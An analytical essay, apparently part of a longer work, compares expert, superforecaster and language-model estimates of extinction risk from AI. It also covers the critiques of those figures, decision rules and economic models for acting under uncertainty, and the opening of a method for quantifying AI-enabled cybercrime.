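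Unlike surveys, forecasting tournaments reward participants. Organizers can pay for accuracy on a question about next year, but they can't wait until 2100 to award a prize, and no one would be alive to receive one for correctly predicting extinction. For its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what other participants would say, and more accurate predictions of others' answers earned better scores. For example, someone who believes the risk is 5% might predict that the median superforecaster will say 0.5% and the median expert 3%. Only the predictions about others count toward the score, so it measures how well participants know each other's opinions. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, cites evidence that people who score well also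 make accurate short-range forecasts. It is unknown whether they are also more accurate over decades.

### AI researchers in 2023

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe what was then the largest survey of AI researchers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they invited people who had published at one of six leading venues in 2022, and offered them $50 to take part. They received replies from 2,778 people, 15% of those they reached. Each person saw one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

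| Cause of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

As with Carlsmith's reviewers, the means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. For example, five people who answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 12% and 61% would have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, the same as for the researchers in the first row.

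The median also doubled when the question mentioned loss of control. The same happened in the 2022 survey, with far fewer respondents, so the effect is unlikely to be chance. Adding a 100-year deadline hardly changed the answers. Either the researchers expected nearly all of the danger to come within a century, or they paid little attention to the deadline.

The same researchers were also inconsistent about how soon AI would overtake people. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform humans at every task by 2047, but the chance that machines could do every occupation didn't reach 50% until 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues take such inconsistencies as a sign that even the combined answers are not an accurate guide, though they think AI researchers are still among the people best placed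 to guess.

The researchers expected AI to take about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Live Science reported that OpenAI published a solution to one of these in September 2026, less than three years after the survey. The 5% median therefore comes from people who expected at least some AI abilities to arrive much later than they did. It is not known how the same people would answer now.

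### The 2022 tournament

The tournament took much more of its participants' time. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various threats made forecasts, first alone and then in teams, and wrote down their arguments. About 30 of the experts specialized in AI. The organizers defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000.

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. For extinction by 2030, eight years away at the time, the median expert gave 0.02%, 200 times the median superforecaster's 0.0001%.

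The superforecasters may have given lower numbers because they expected advanced AI to come later. A follow-up survey, which only some participants answered, allows a rough check. When those participants assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. Most of the gap remained, so the two groups mainly disagreed about what AGI would do. Teams that argued for low numbers wrote that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill them. Teams that argued for high numbers listed many possible weapons and noted that an AI might need to succeed only once.

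Neither side changed its views much over four months of argument, although participants could win prizes for persuasive reasoning. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if people were weighing the evidence impartially. They suggest that people look for evidence that supports their own view when they run little risk of soon being proved embarrassingly wrong. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were about the long term.

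Participants also gave more ordinary reasons for the lack of agreement. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one recalled that replies came from a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and took more than a week, by which time he or she had forgotten the subject. Others blamed the format of written comment threads. The tournament is therefore good evidence that this kind of exchange does not produce agreement, but weaker evidence that no other method could.

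Differences in who took part and who dropped out may explain some of the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement regard AI as a leading threat to humanity. According to another commenter, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

Reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict other people's forecasts, gives the sceptics only weak support. Those who scored best gave lower risks, and the top fifth of the AI experts had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, but that fifth was only five people. The superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group in which many had discussed forecasts with one another for years. The institute's later check on short-range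 accuracy, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, could cover only questions whose answers were already known.

### The 2026 panel

The institute's forecasts of cybercrime and democratic decline came from a panel called LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other experts, superforecasters and members of the public, which the institute plans to continue for three years. Repeated surveys of one panel can show opinions changing, which is hard to see when each survey recruits new people.

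In May and June 2026, the panel also estimated the chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe. The tournament had used the same threshold of 10% of people dying, so its medians can be compared with the panel's.

| Who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, assuming slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
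| LEAP experts, 2026, assuming rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The LEAP experts thought a catastrophe by 2100 would be five times as likely with rapid AI progress as with slow progress, where rapid means that AI at least matches the best humans by 2030. The median expert attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Speed itself may not account for the whole increase, because rapid progress is also more likely in a world where governments have failed to restrain AI.

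The LEAP experts gave a lower figure for 2100, even when they assumed rapid progress, than the AI experts gave in 2022 without that assumption. AI became far more capable between the two panels, so the difference is probably due more to who was on each panel than to any fall in the danger.

Neither LEAP figure is a plain forecast, because each assumes a scenario. Someone who gave rapid progress a 30% chance and slow progress a 70% chance would get

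0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%.

The panel also considered a scenario between the two, so the real sum has another term. The weights are hard to get from the panel's answers. In an earlier round, the institute asked which of three scenarios would best match reality, and reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. But reality can be closer to the rapid scenario than to the others and still fall well short of it. The question also required panellists to predict how the panel would later judge events, which is not quite the same as predicting the events. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, describes this second problem, and the institute corrected both the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

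LEAP also asked about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The superforecasters' low estimates of extinction therefore come from doubt that a serious AI accident would lead to human extinction, not from a general belief that AI is safe. Other superforecasters expressed a similar doubt when they considered Carlsmith's premises.

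### Whether two panels can both be right

The highest figure for the near future comes from the Delphi study. Its experts assessed 24 kinds of risk, each rating only the ones they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over five years. One risk was dangerous capabilities, such as deception, hacking and weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from these capabilities by September 2030 if nobody adds new safeguards, and 12% if companies and governments adopt practical, cost-effective ones.

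The 21.5% is the estimated chance of catastrophic harm, meaning harm that kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion, or does comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. According to MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*, experts were told to rate cases with several types of harm by the highest level that any type reached. A purely financial disaster could therefore reach the top of the scale. Because the experts gave one number for all these outcomes, nobody can work out how much of the 21.5% refers to deaths.

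Small losses might also add up to a catastrophe. In PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, one panellist complains that the damage would exceed $1 million if AI put 200 graphic designers on $50,000 a year out of work for a year, even if everyone else benefited. The designers would lose $10 million in total, and the losses would reach $100 billion if two million people lost such jobs for a year. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) gives the study's thresholds correctly but calls a catastrophic outcome "an event", which suggests a single disaster more than the experts' question did.

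LEAP's question about a harm event used the same sum of money, so the two answers should be comparable. The institute writes that, if such an event occurs, forecasters gave 50% odds that it would happen by 2035. The next sentence gives a one-in-four chance by 2031, without repeating the condition. If the condition still applies, and means that the event happens by 2050, the experts' overall chance by 2031 is

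0.62 × 0.25 = 15.5%.

This reading is probably right, because it implies a fairly steady rise, from 15.5% by 2031 to 31% by 2035 and 62% by 2050. If the one in four were the overall chance, the risk would reach 25% by 2031 and then grow by only six points in the next four years, just as AI was becoming more powerful. The calculation is approximate because multiplying two medians does not generally give the median of the products.

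| | Delphi study | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths needed | More than 1 million | At least 50 |
| Or damage of | More than $100 billion | At least $100 billion |
| Other harm that counts | Comparable damage to rights, democracy, privacy and so on | None |
| Covers | Dangerous capabilities only | Any AI-driven event |
| Assumption about safeguards | No new ones | None stated |
| Deadline | September 2030 | 2031 |
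| Figure reported | Mean | Median |
| Answer | 21.5% | About 15.5% |

Any single event that met the Delphi study's threshold for deaths or money would also meet LEAP's. LEAP's threshold is far lower, since an accident with 50 deaths is enough, and it applies to every kind of AI-driven event. LEAP's probability should therefore be higher, probably much higher, but it is six percentage points lower.

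Both answers could still be right if at least six of the 21.5 percentage points came from harm that LEAP leaves out, such as damage to democracy or losses that built up without any single event. The assumption about safeguards could also account for much of the difference. An expert who thought new safeguards were as likely as not would average 21.5% and 12% and get about 17%. The Delphi experts' median may well be lower than their mean, too. The median would match LEAP's figure if the mean were only 1.4 times as high. Among AI researchers in 2023, the mean was three times the median.

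These explanations can remove the contradiction, but they don't make the two panels agree. LEAP's 15.5% also covers failures in power grids and hospitals, crashes, and military accidents that kill 50 people but cost far less than $100 billion. If disasters of that size are much more common than ones costing $100 billion, as they are in most industries, LEAP's experts must think the larger kind quite unlikely by 2031. The Delphi experts apparently think otherwise. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* warns that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such a study and rate only their own field may be unusually worried.

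The Delphi experts also gave 18 of the 24 risks a probability above 10% each. These probabilities can't be added together, because one disaster could belong to several categories. The experts did not estimate the chance that at least one of the risks would happen.

### Who answers, and how the question is put

Answers to nearly the same question vary with who is asked. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security asked attendees, who lead work on AI safety and on other threats to humanity, for the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, with a range of 5% to 95%. People who think the danger is negligible rarely make a career of reducing it, so this group was bound to be more worried than AI researchers in general. These leaders may also know more about the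 arguments, but their average cannot show how much of their worry comes from knowledge and how much from selection.

An audience at Harvard was even more worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% before the event began, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The organizers had adapted the researchers' question slightly, offered ranges to choose from and asked it more than two years later. But part of the difference surely arose because worried people are more likely to attend an event about extinction.

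Suppose, as an invented example, that a fifth of the people in a field put the risk at 40% and everyone else puts it at 2%. The mean estimate across the field is 9.6%. If the worried people are three times as likely to answer a survey, they make up 43% of the replies, and the mean rises to 18% while the median stays at 2%. If they are five times as likely to answer, they become a majority, and the median jumps to 40%. Medians are safer than means when selection is mild, but strong selection can shift them abruptly. Grace and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by describing their survey vaguely in the invitations, and found no sign of a large bias among those who replied.

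It is also unclear who counts as an expert. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many skilled machine learning researchers know little about the core ideas of AI safety. Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had thought more about the risks tended to give higher estimates. This may be because studying the risks makes people more worried, or because people who are already worried are more likely to study them.

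The format of a question can affect estimates of small probabilities even more than who is answering. In a survey connected with the tournament, college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the format. Those who saw examples of very unlikely events, with their odds, gave far lower estimates than those who were asked only for a percentage. People who want to say "possible but very unlikely" may write 1% when asked for a percentage and one in a million when shown the examples.

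An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants would be less easily swayed, because the experts already had opinions and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but the effect on the public was so large that even if the factor were a thousand times smaller, estimates would still differ a thousandfold. Until somebody runs the same experiment on experts, the difference between 3% and 0.38% is too small to support much of a conclusion.

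### What language models answered

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked the models themselves the main question from the 2023 survey. On 6 November 2026, he sent it to general-purpose models from many developers, five times at each reasoning setting they offer, and analysed the answers from 241 models. Each reply had to include a probability, a range, the most likely cause and a short explanation.

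The models' median estimate was 10%. The middle 90% of estimates ranged from 3.5% to 15.8% among the models, and from 0% to 70% among the AI researchers. In 88% of the models' replies, the most likely cause given was loss of control over AI. Letting models reason for longer hardly changed their best estimates, though it raised the upper end of their ranges. Estimates rose with the price of the model, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Price is a rough guide to ability, but newer models, which also tend to be more able, did not give higher estimates than older ones.

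Kauk does not regard the answers as independent judgements. The models learned from much of the same human writing, which probably includes the survey question and its published results, and developers then trained them further in how to answer. In 18% of the explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, then n models give an average only as reliable as that of

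n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, which is an invented figure, the 241 models are worth about two. The close agreement between them is what one would expect from shared sources, and says little about whether 10% is right.

Skill at forecasting would not remove this problem. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares models with people on questions that events soon settle, which reveals the models' errors. Estimates of extinction risk can't be corrected this way. Kauk suggests testing whether models still give similar answers when developers leave the published estimates out of their training data. If they did, they could not be copying those estimates, although they would still have learned from other human writing about AI.

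## Whether such a probability means anything, and how to decide without one

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should disregard all of these figures. They don't object to scholars forecasting extinction, or to companies using the forecasts in their own decisions, but they oppose governments relying on the forecasts to restrict what people may do. A democratic government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons, and Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody has good enough reasons for any particular estimate.

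### Past cases, theory and track records

Most estimates of risk come from counting past cases. A car insurer has to judge which drivers count as similar, and that choice might shift the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Philip Tetlock, whose research introduced superforecasters, argues that the method also works for unusual political events. Greece had never left the euro, but forecasters could treat its leaving as an example of a failed negotiation or of a withdrawal from an international agreement. People have compared extinction by AI to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these comparisons bears on whether people can build superintelligence or would lose control of it.

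A good theory can make it possible to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. No asteroid has ended a civilization, yet scientists can estimate the chance that one will. They have observed thousands of small impacts and extrapolate from these to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of how training leads to loss of control. Carlsmith's calculation from six premises resembles the asteroid estimate in form, but every number in it is his own judgement.

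A forecaster with neither past cases nor a theory to rely on can still cite a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this fails for rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. This forecaster overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold but loses hardly any points for it. Under the logarithmic score, a common way of grading forecasts, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is better, if the two forecast different events with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under the same score, the penalty is unlimited for ruling out something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to err on the high side.

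The figure of 100 million exaggerates the difficulty, because very few of the imagined events are rare. If someone gave 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and those estimates were right, there would be only a 5% chance that none of the events happened, so a few hundred rare events would be enough to expose the habit. But nobody can find 300 events that resemble extinction by AI, so the problem with track records is mostly the same lack of past cases.

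### What refusing a number commits people to

Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting website Metaculus, replied to the essay in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She argues that probabilities are useful to policymakers even for unique and distant events, partly because they make forecasters accountable. Narayanan and Kapoor had complained that people interpret the same number in very different ways. For example, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, about a thousand times what they would call optimistic. But the example also supports Hickman. If Khan had said only that she was optimistic, readers could not have told how far her view was from Narayanan and Kapoor's.

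People also have to act on some degree of belief, whether or not they state it. Suppose that a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm, and that a safeguard would halve its probability but do 20 units of harm itself. The safeguard is worth adopting if the probability of catastrophe without it is above 4%, because half of 4% of 1,000 is 20. A government that rejects the safeguard and declines to estimate the danger is acting as though the probability were below 4%.

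Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a defensible rule about who must argue first, but it isn't evidence that the danger is small. A reader commenting on their essay pointed out that uncertainty leaves room for a high danger as well as a low one. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is a claim about the quantity they say nobody can estimate. They want policies that would do some good even if the danger were negligible. The same reader asked why the policies should not also have to work if the danger is high.

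Another reader pointed out that policymakers can't tell from a single p(doom) how much a given measure would change the danger, which is what they need to know. Scientists can estimate the danger from asteroids on the assumption that nobody tries to deflect one. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on controlling their models anyway in order to sell reliable products. Forecasters can partly get round this by giving two forecasts, one with new safeguards and one without, as the experts in the Delphi study did. The difference between the two forecasts is more important for choosing a policy than either forecast alone.

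### Checking the forecasters

Narayanan and Kapoor do accept forecasts of AI milestones, because forecasters can build a track record on them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes regular tournaments on events six months to two years away, so that policymakers can give more weight to the forecasters who do well. Such questions need careful wording. Metaculus users gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, but only because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams.

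The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) is a check of this kind. By the middle of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers. Four of those 38 were about what AI could do. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
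| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply their ratios, and together they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four happened largely because language models improved faster than people expected. Counted as one piece of evidence, they favour the experts' view by only about 2.5 to 1.

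Over all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found the experts and superforecasters about equally accurate, and both far more accurate than educated members of the public. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts did worse. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50.

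Individual forecasters nevertheless failed to beat two simple formulas, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Their success is little reassurance about extinction, since anyone who always expects no change will miss every unprecedented disaster.

The institute also compared each person's accuracy on short-range questions with his or her estimates of long-term risk, and found correlations close to zero. The short-range record therefore supports neither the superforecasters' low estimates nor the experts' higher ones. The comparison could still have missed a real connection. In the tournaments simulated in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019), even 100 questions were too few to separate skill from luck, because chance in the outcomes had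 a much larger effect than the differences between people.

The results bear on how soon powerful AI will arrive, but none of the 38 answers shows what such AI would do to people. The tournament's follow-up survey suggests that correcting the superforecasters' timing would make them more worried, but still less worried than the experts. Karger and colleagues, who ran the tournament, acknowledge that even skilled forecasters have a limited ability to predict unprecedented events. The next large batch of answers is due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

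### Ranges and scenarios

Someone who cannot defend a single probability may be able to defend a range, such as 0.1% to 30%. Averaging that range into one number gives different results depending on the method. Spreading belief evenly from 0.1% to 30% gives a mean of 15%. Spreading it evenly over orders of magnitude, so that 0.1% to 1% counts as much as 1% to 10%, gives 5.2%. The evidence does not show which method is right, and a person who has only a range cannot calculate an expected loss.

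Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, publishes a whole distribution, which conveys more than a single number would. The best estimate is a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, but Bates prefers to stress that the risk is more likely than not below 3%, because averages mislead when the inputs are uncertain by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still applies, because Bates had to judge how uncertain each input was without past cases to draw on.

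*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the deeper problem is that nobody can list everything that might go wrong, so there is nothing to assign probabilities to. It proposes borrowing a method from terrorism insurance. The US government gives insurers detailed descriptions of hypothetical attacks and requires them to estimate their losses from each. In one, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at eleven on a Tuesday morning, with a light wind from the southwest.

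Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write AI disaster scenarios in similar detail and that independent underwriters estimate how often each might happen and what it would cost. The two teams would repeat the exercise regularly. A disaster expected once in 50 years and costing $500 billion, for example, would add $10 billion to the expected yearly loss. The underwriters would still be guessing, but about narrower questions, and an implausible step can be easier to spot in a detailed scenario than behind the phrase "AI catastrophe". The method suits large accidents and attacks better than extinction, because insurers have no reason to price extinction.

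### One choice under three rules

The safeguard example can show how people might choose when they know only a range for the danger. Suppose the danger is between 0.1% and 30%, and people can also stop development, which loses 90 points and removes the danger completely. The table gives the expected loss from each choice, including the points lost by making the choice itself. The last column gives the largest regret, which is the most a choice could lose compared with the best choice at the same level of danger.

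| Choice | Loss if the danger is 0.1% | Loss if the danger is 30% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 1 | 300 | 210 |
| Add safeguards | 20.5 | 170 | 80 |
| Stop | 90 | 90 | 89 |

A person who minimizes expected loss needs a single probability. They carry on if it is below 4%, add safeguards if it is between 4% and 14%, and stop if it is above 14%. The two ways of averaging the range give 5.2% and 15%, so the first leads to adding safeguards and the second to stopping. Someone who settled on 1% would carry on.

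Under the precautionary principle, people should guard against a grave danger without waiting for proof of it. The strictest version is to prepare for the worst that the evidence allows. Here that means stopping, because the most it could lose is 90 points, while the other choices could lose 170 or 300. People who follow this rule ignore how unlikely the top of the range may be, and they can overlook the dangers of the cautious choice. If competitors abroad carried on and half the danger remained, stopping could lose 240 points, and people following the same rule would then choose safeguards.

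Someone who minimizes the largest regret adds safeguards, since 80 is the lowest figure in the last column. This is an appealing compromise, but under this rule, removing a rejected option can change the choice between the others. Suppose a new law forbids carrying on. At 0.1%, stopping loses 69.5 points more than safeguards. At 30%, safeguards lose 80 points more than stopping. The largest regret is now 69.5 for stopping and 80 for safeguards, so the same person should stop, although nothing about either remaining choice has changed.

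Because each rule has such faults, people often look for a choice that does tolerably well whatever the true risk is. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its computing power among making models more capable, safety research and serving customers. One policy is to take extra power for safety research from customers, mostly early on. This lowers the chance of catastrophe to 51% if it would be 75% at full speed, and to 14% if it would be 25%. In both cases the result is within one percentage point of the best policy Gan tested that also cuts capability research.

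If a company accepted the model, it could adopt the policy without first settling whether the danger was 25% or 75%. It would still have to accept Gan's assumptions about how much safety research achieves. The two cases also don't cover the whole dispute, since most people who give estimates put the danger well below 25%.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Narayanan and Kapoor compare the "mathematical blackmail" of tiny probabilities and vast losses to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God even if he almost certainly doesn't exist, because the reward would be infinite. If the future could hold a million billion lives (an invented figure), a one-in-a-billion chance of losing them is an expected loss of a million lives. A government that accepted this reasoning might spend its whole budget on preventing that loss. It would also have to take seriously any other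 danger that someone imagined with a loss of that size.

The usual reply is that the disputed probabilities are not tiny. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about one in 260, Hinton's lower figure is one in ten, and people routinely insure against less likely events. The reply also holds without counting future generations. Gowers has remarked that cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save eight million expected lives. Counting only living people also limits the possible loss to about eight billion lives, so a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths, enough to justify ordinary precautions but not drastic ones.

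This rebuts the comparison with Pascal for anyone who has grounds for a figure like 1%. It doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's main complaint, that nobody has such grounds and the true figure might be far lower. The problem of tiny probabilities can also return when people consider a single action. One research grant might change the danger by only one chance in a billion, even if the danger is 10%. Such a small effect is no reason to refuse the grant if many similar grants together would make a noticeable difference, as votes do in an election, but somebody has to show that they would.

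### How much spending or delay a risk would justify

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, has calculated what avoiding a given risk would be worth to people alive now. American agencies commonly value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head. This is an upper limit on how much to spend, because the spending may not work.

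Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, therefore adds assumptions about what money can do. In his main case the danger comes once, after ten years. Unlimited spending could remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of that half. If δ is the risk with no spending, the best share of output to spend each year, s, then satisfies

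e^(6.93s) = 423δ(1 − s)².

The left side rises because each further dollar buys less safety. The right side represents the value of the lives at stake, and falls because each further cut in consumption hurts people more. The best share is zero when 423δ is less than 1, which means a risk below about 0.24%.

| Risk over ten years | Best share of output to spend | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% |
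| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 1.2% |
| 10% | About 40% | About 5.3% |

The last row applies Jones's formula to a risk like Hubinger's. The amounts are startling, and they depend heavily on how well the spending works, but there is hardly any evidence about that. At a 1% risk, if money could remove only a fifth of the danger instead of half, the best share would fall from 15.8% to 5.9%. To check the rough size of his answers, Jones points out that Americans gave up nearly 4% of output during the COVID-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

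Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs. The best share to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs and zero in the other third, where the risk was very low or money did little good. But he drew the risk evenly from between 0% and 2%, so he was assuming an average risk of about 1%. A sceptic who thinks the risk is 0.01% would reject that assumption, and Jones's formula would then give a best share of zero.

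Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), he called $100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of American output, easy to justify. He has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of Anthropic since 30 June 2026, according to the author's note in Huxiu's Chinese translation of his journal article. He made all these calculations before then.

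An earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), asks whether to use advanced AI at all if it would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carry a single, immediate risk of killing everyone. The highest risk worth taking depends on how quickly extra income loses its value to people, which economists measure with a number called γ. If γ is 1, doubling anyone's income always adds the same amount of wellbeing. If γ is 2 or more, wellbeing can't rise above a certain level, however high income gets.

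| γ | Highest acceptable risk if AI only raises incomes | If AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives matter so much because AI would then be saving lives as well as putting them at risk. The case with γ at 1 is Pascal's wager in reverse, because if AI could make people infinitely rich, they should accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and prefers values of γ that put a ceiling on wellbeing. His calculations also treat the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everybody dies. As he notes, many people think extinction is worse, and they would accept less risk than the table shows.

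Jones says it may be best to delay AI while people can still make it safer, but he doesn't calculate for how long. His numbers allow a rough answer. If AI would cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, each year of delay adds half a percentage point to everyone's chance of dying. Leaving income aside, a year's delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than that. Someone who puts the total risk at 0.4% could not justify the delay this way, while someone who puts it at 10% could if the year removed more than a twentieth of the risk.

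Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* likewise counts only people who already exist, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many of its assumptions, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, though a badly run pause could do more harm than good. The economist Justin Wolfers is less worried about slowing down. In *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* (2026), he estimates that all the money invested in AI equals only a year or two of American economic growth. This addresses the concern about lost investment, but not the concern that people would die waiting for a cure.

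Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Jones expects bottlenecks to delay the large economic gains from AI, but he adds that the same bottlenecks may bring the harm forward. When an economy depends on each of several systems, an attacker who uses AI to disable one of them, such as the financial system, can do enormous damage. Jones would use the years before the gains arrive to prepare.

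## How much harm people could do with the models

The attacks Jones worries about are examples of misuse, which means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. Misuse is easier to estimate than extinction because people committed fraud, broke into computers and tried to make biological weapons before language models existed. An analyst can start with what these people achieve without AI and then estimate the uplift, which is how much a model raises someone's chance of causing a given harm compared with other available tools.

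### Six steps from a scenario to a yearly loss

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a procedure in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply the procedure to computer crime in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

Researchers begin by choosing scenarios. Combining every type of attacker, target and attack would give hundreds of possibilities, so they keep a few that are plausible, that have been common in the past, or in which AI seems likely to help most. The study of computer crime uses nine scenarios, including one in which gangs lock the data of small and medium-sized firms and demand a ransom.

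The second step is to break each scenario into four parameters: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. An attack has several stages that must all work, so its chance of success is the product of the chances of success at each stage.

Next comes the baseline, which is the yearly damage without AI. Murray and colleagues take it from incident reports and industry surveys, and ask a specialist to review it. To test one reviewer, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a scenario, along with the reasons given for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. Their baseline for the ransom gangs is

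10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

The data behind this estimate are poor, since surveys of the average ransom differ by a factor of about four. But if everyone thought to work in ransomware earned as much as the members of these gangs, ransoms would total about $600 million a year, not far from one count of $813 million for 2024.

The fourth step is to pick indicators, which are measurable facts about a model that should correlate with its usefulness to a criminal. Murray and colleagues use two benchmarks of 40 hacking tasks each. Trials with human participants would be more informative, but they are expensive and soon out of date, whereas anyone can rerun a benchmark on each new model.

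The fifth step, mapping benchmark scores to uplift, relies on judgement. Experts are given a series of increasingly difficult tasks and, for each task, estimate what each parameter would become if that task were the hardest a model could solve. Nine security specialists did this for the ransom gangs, discussed their answers and revised them. Each specialist had to make 50 estimates for that one scenario, so Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts for the other eight scenarios.

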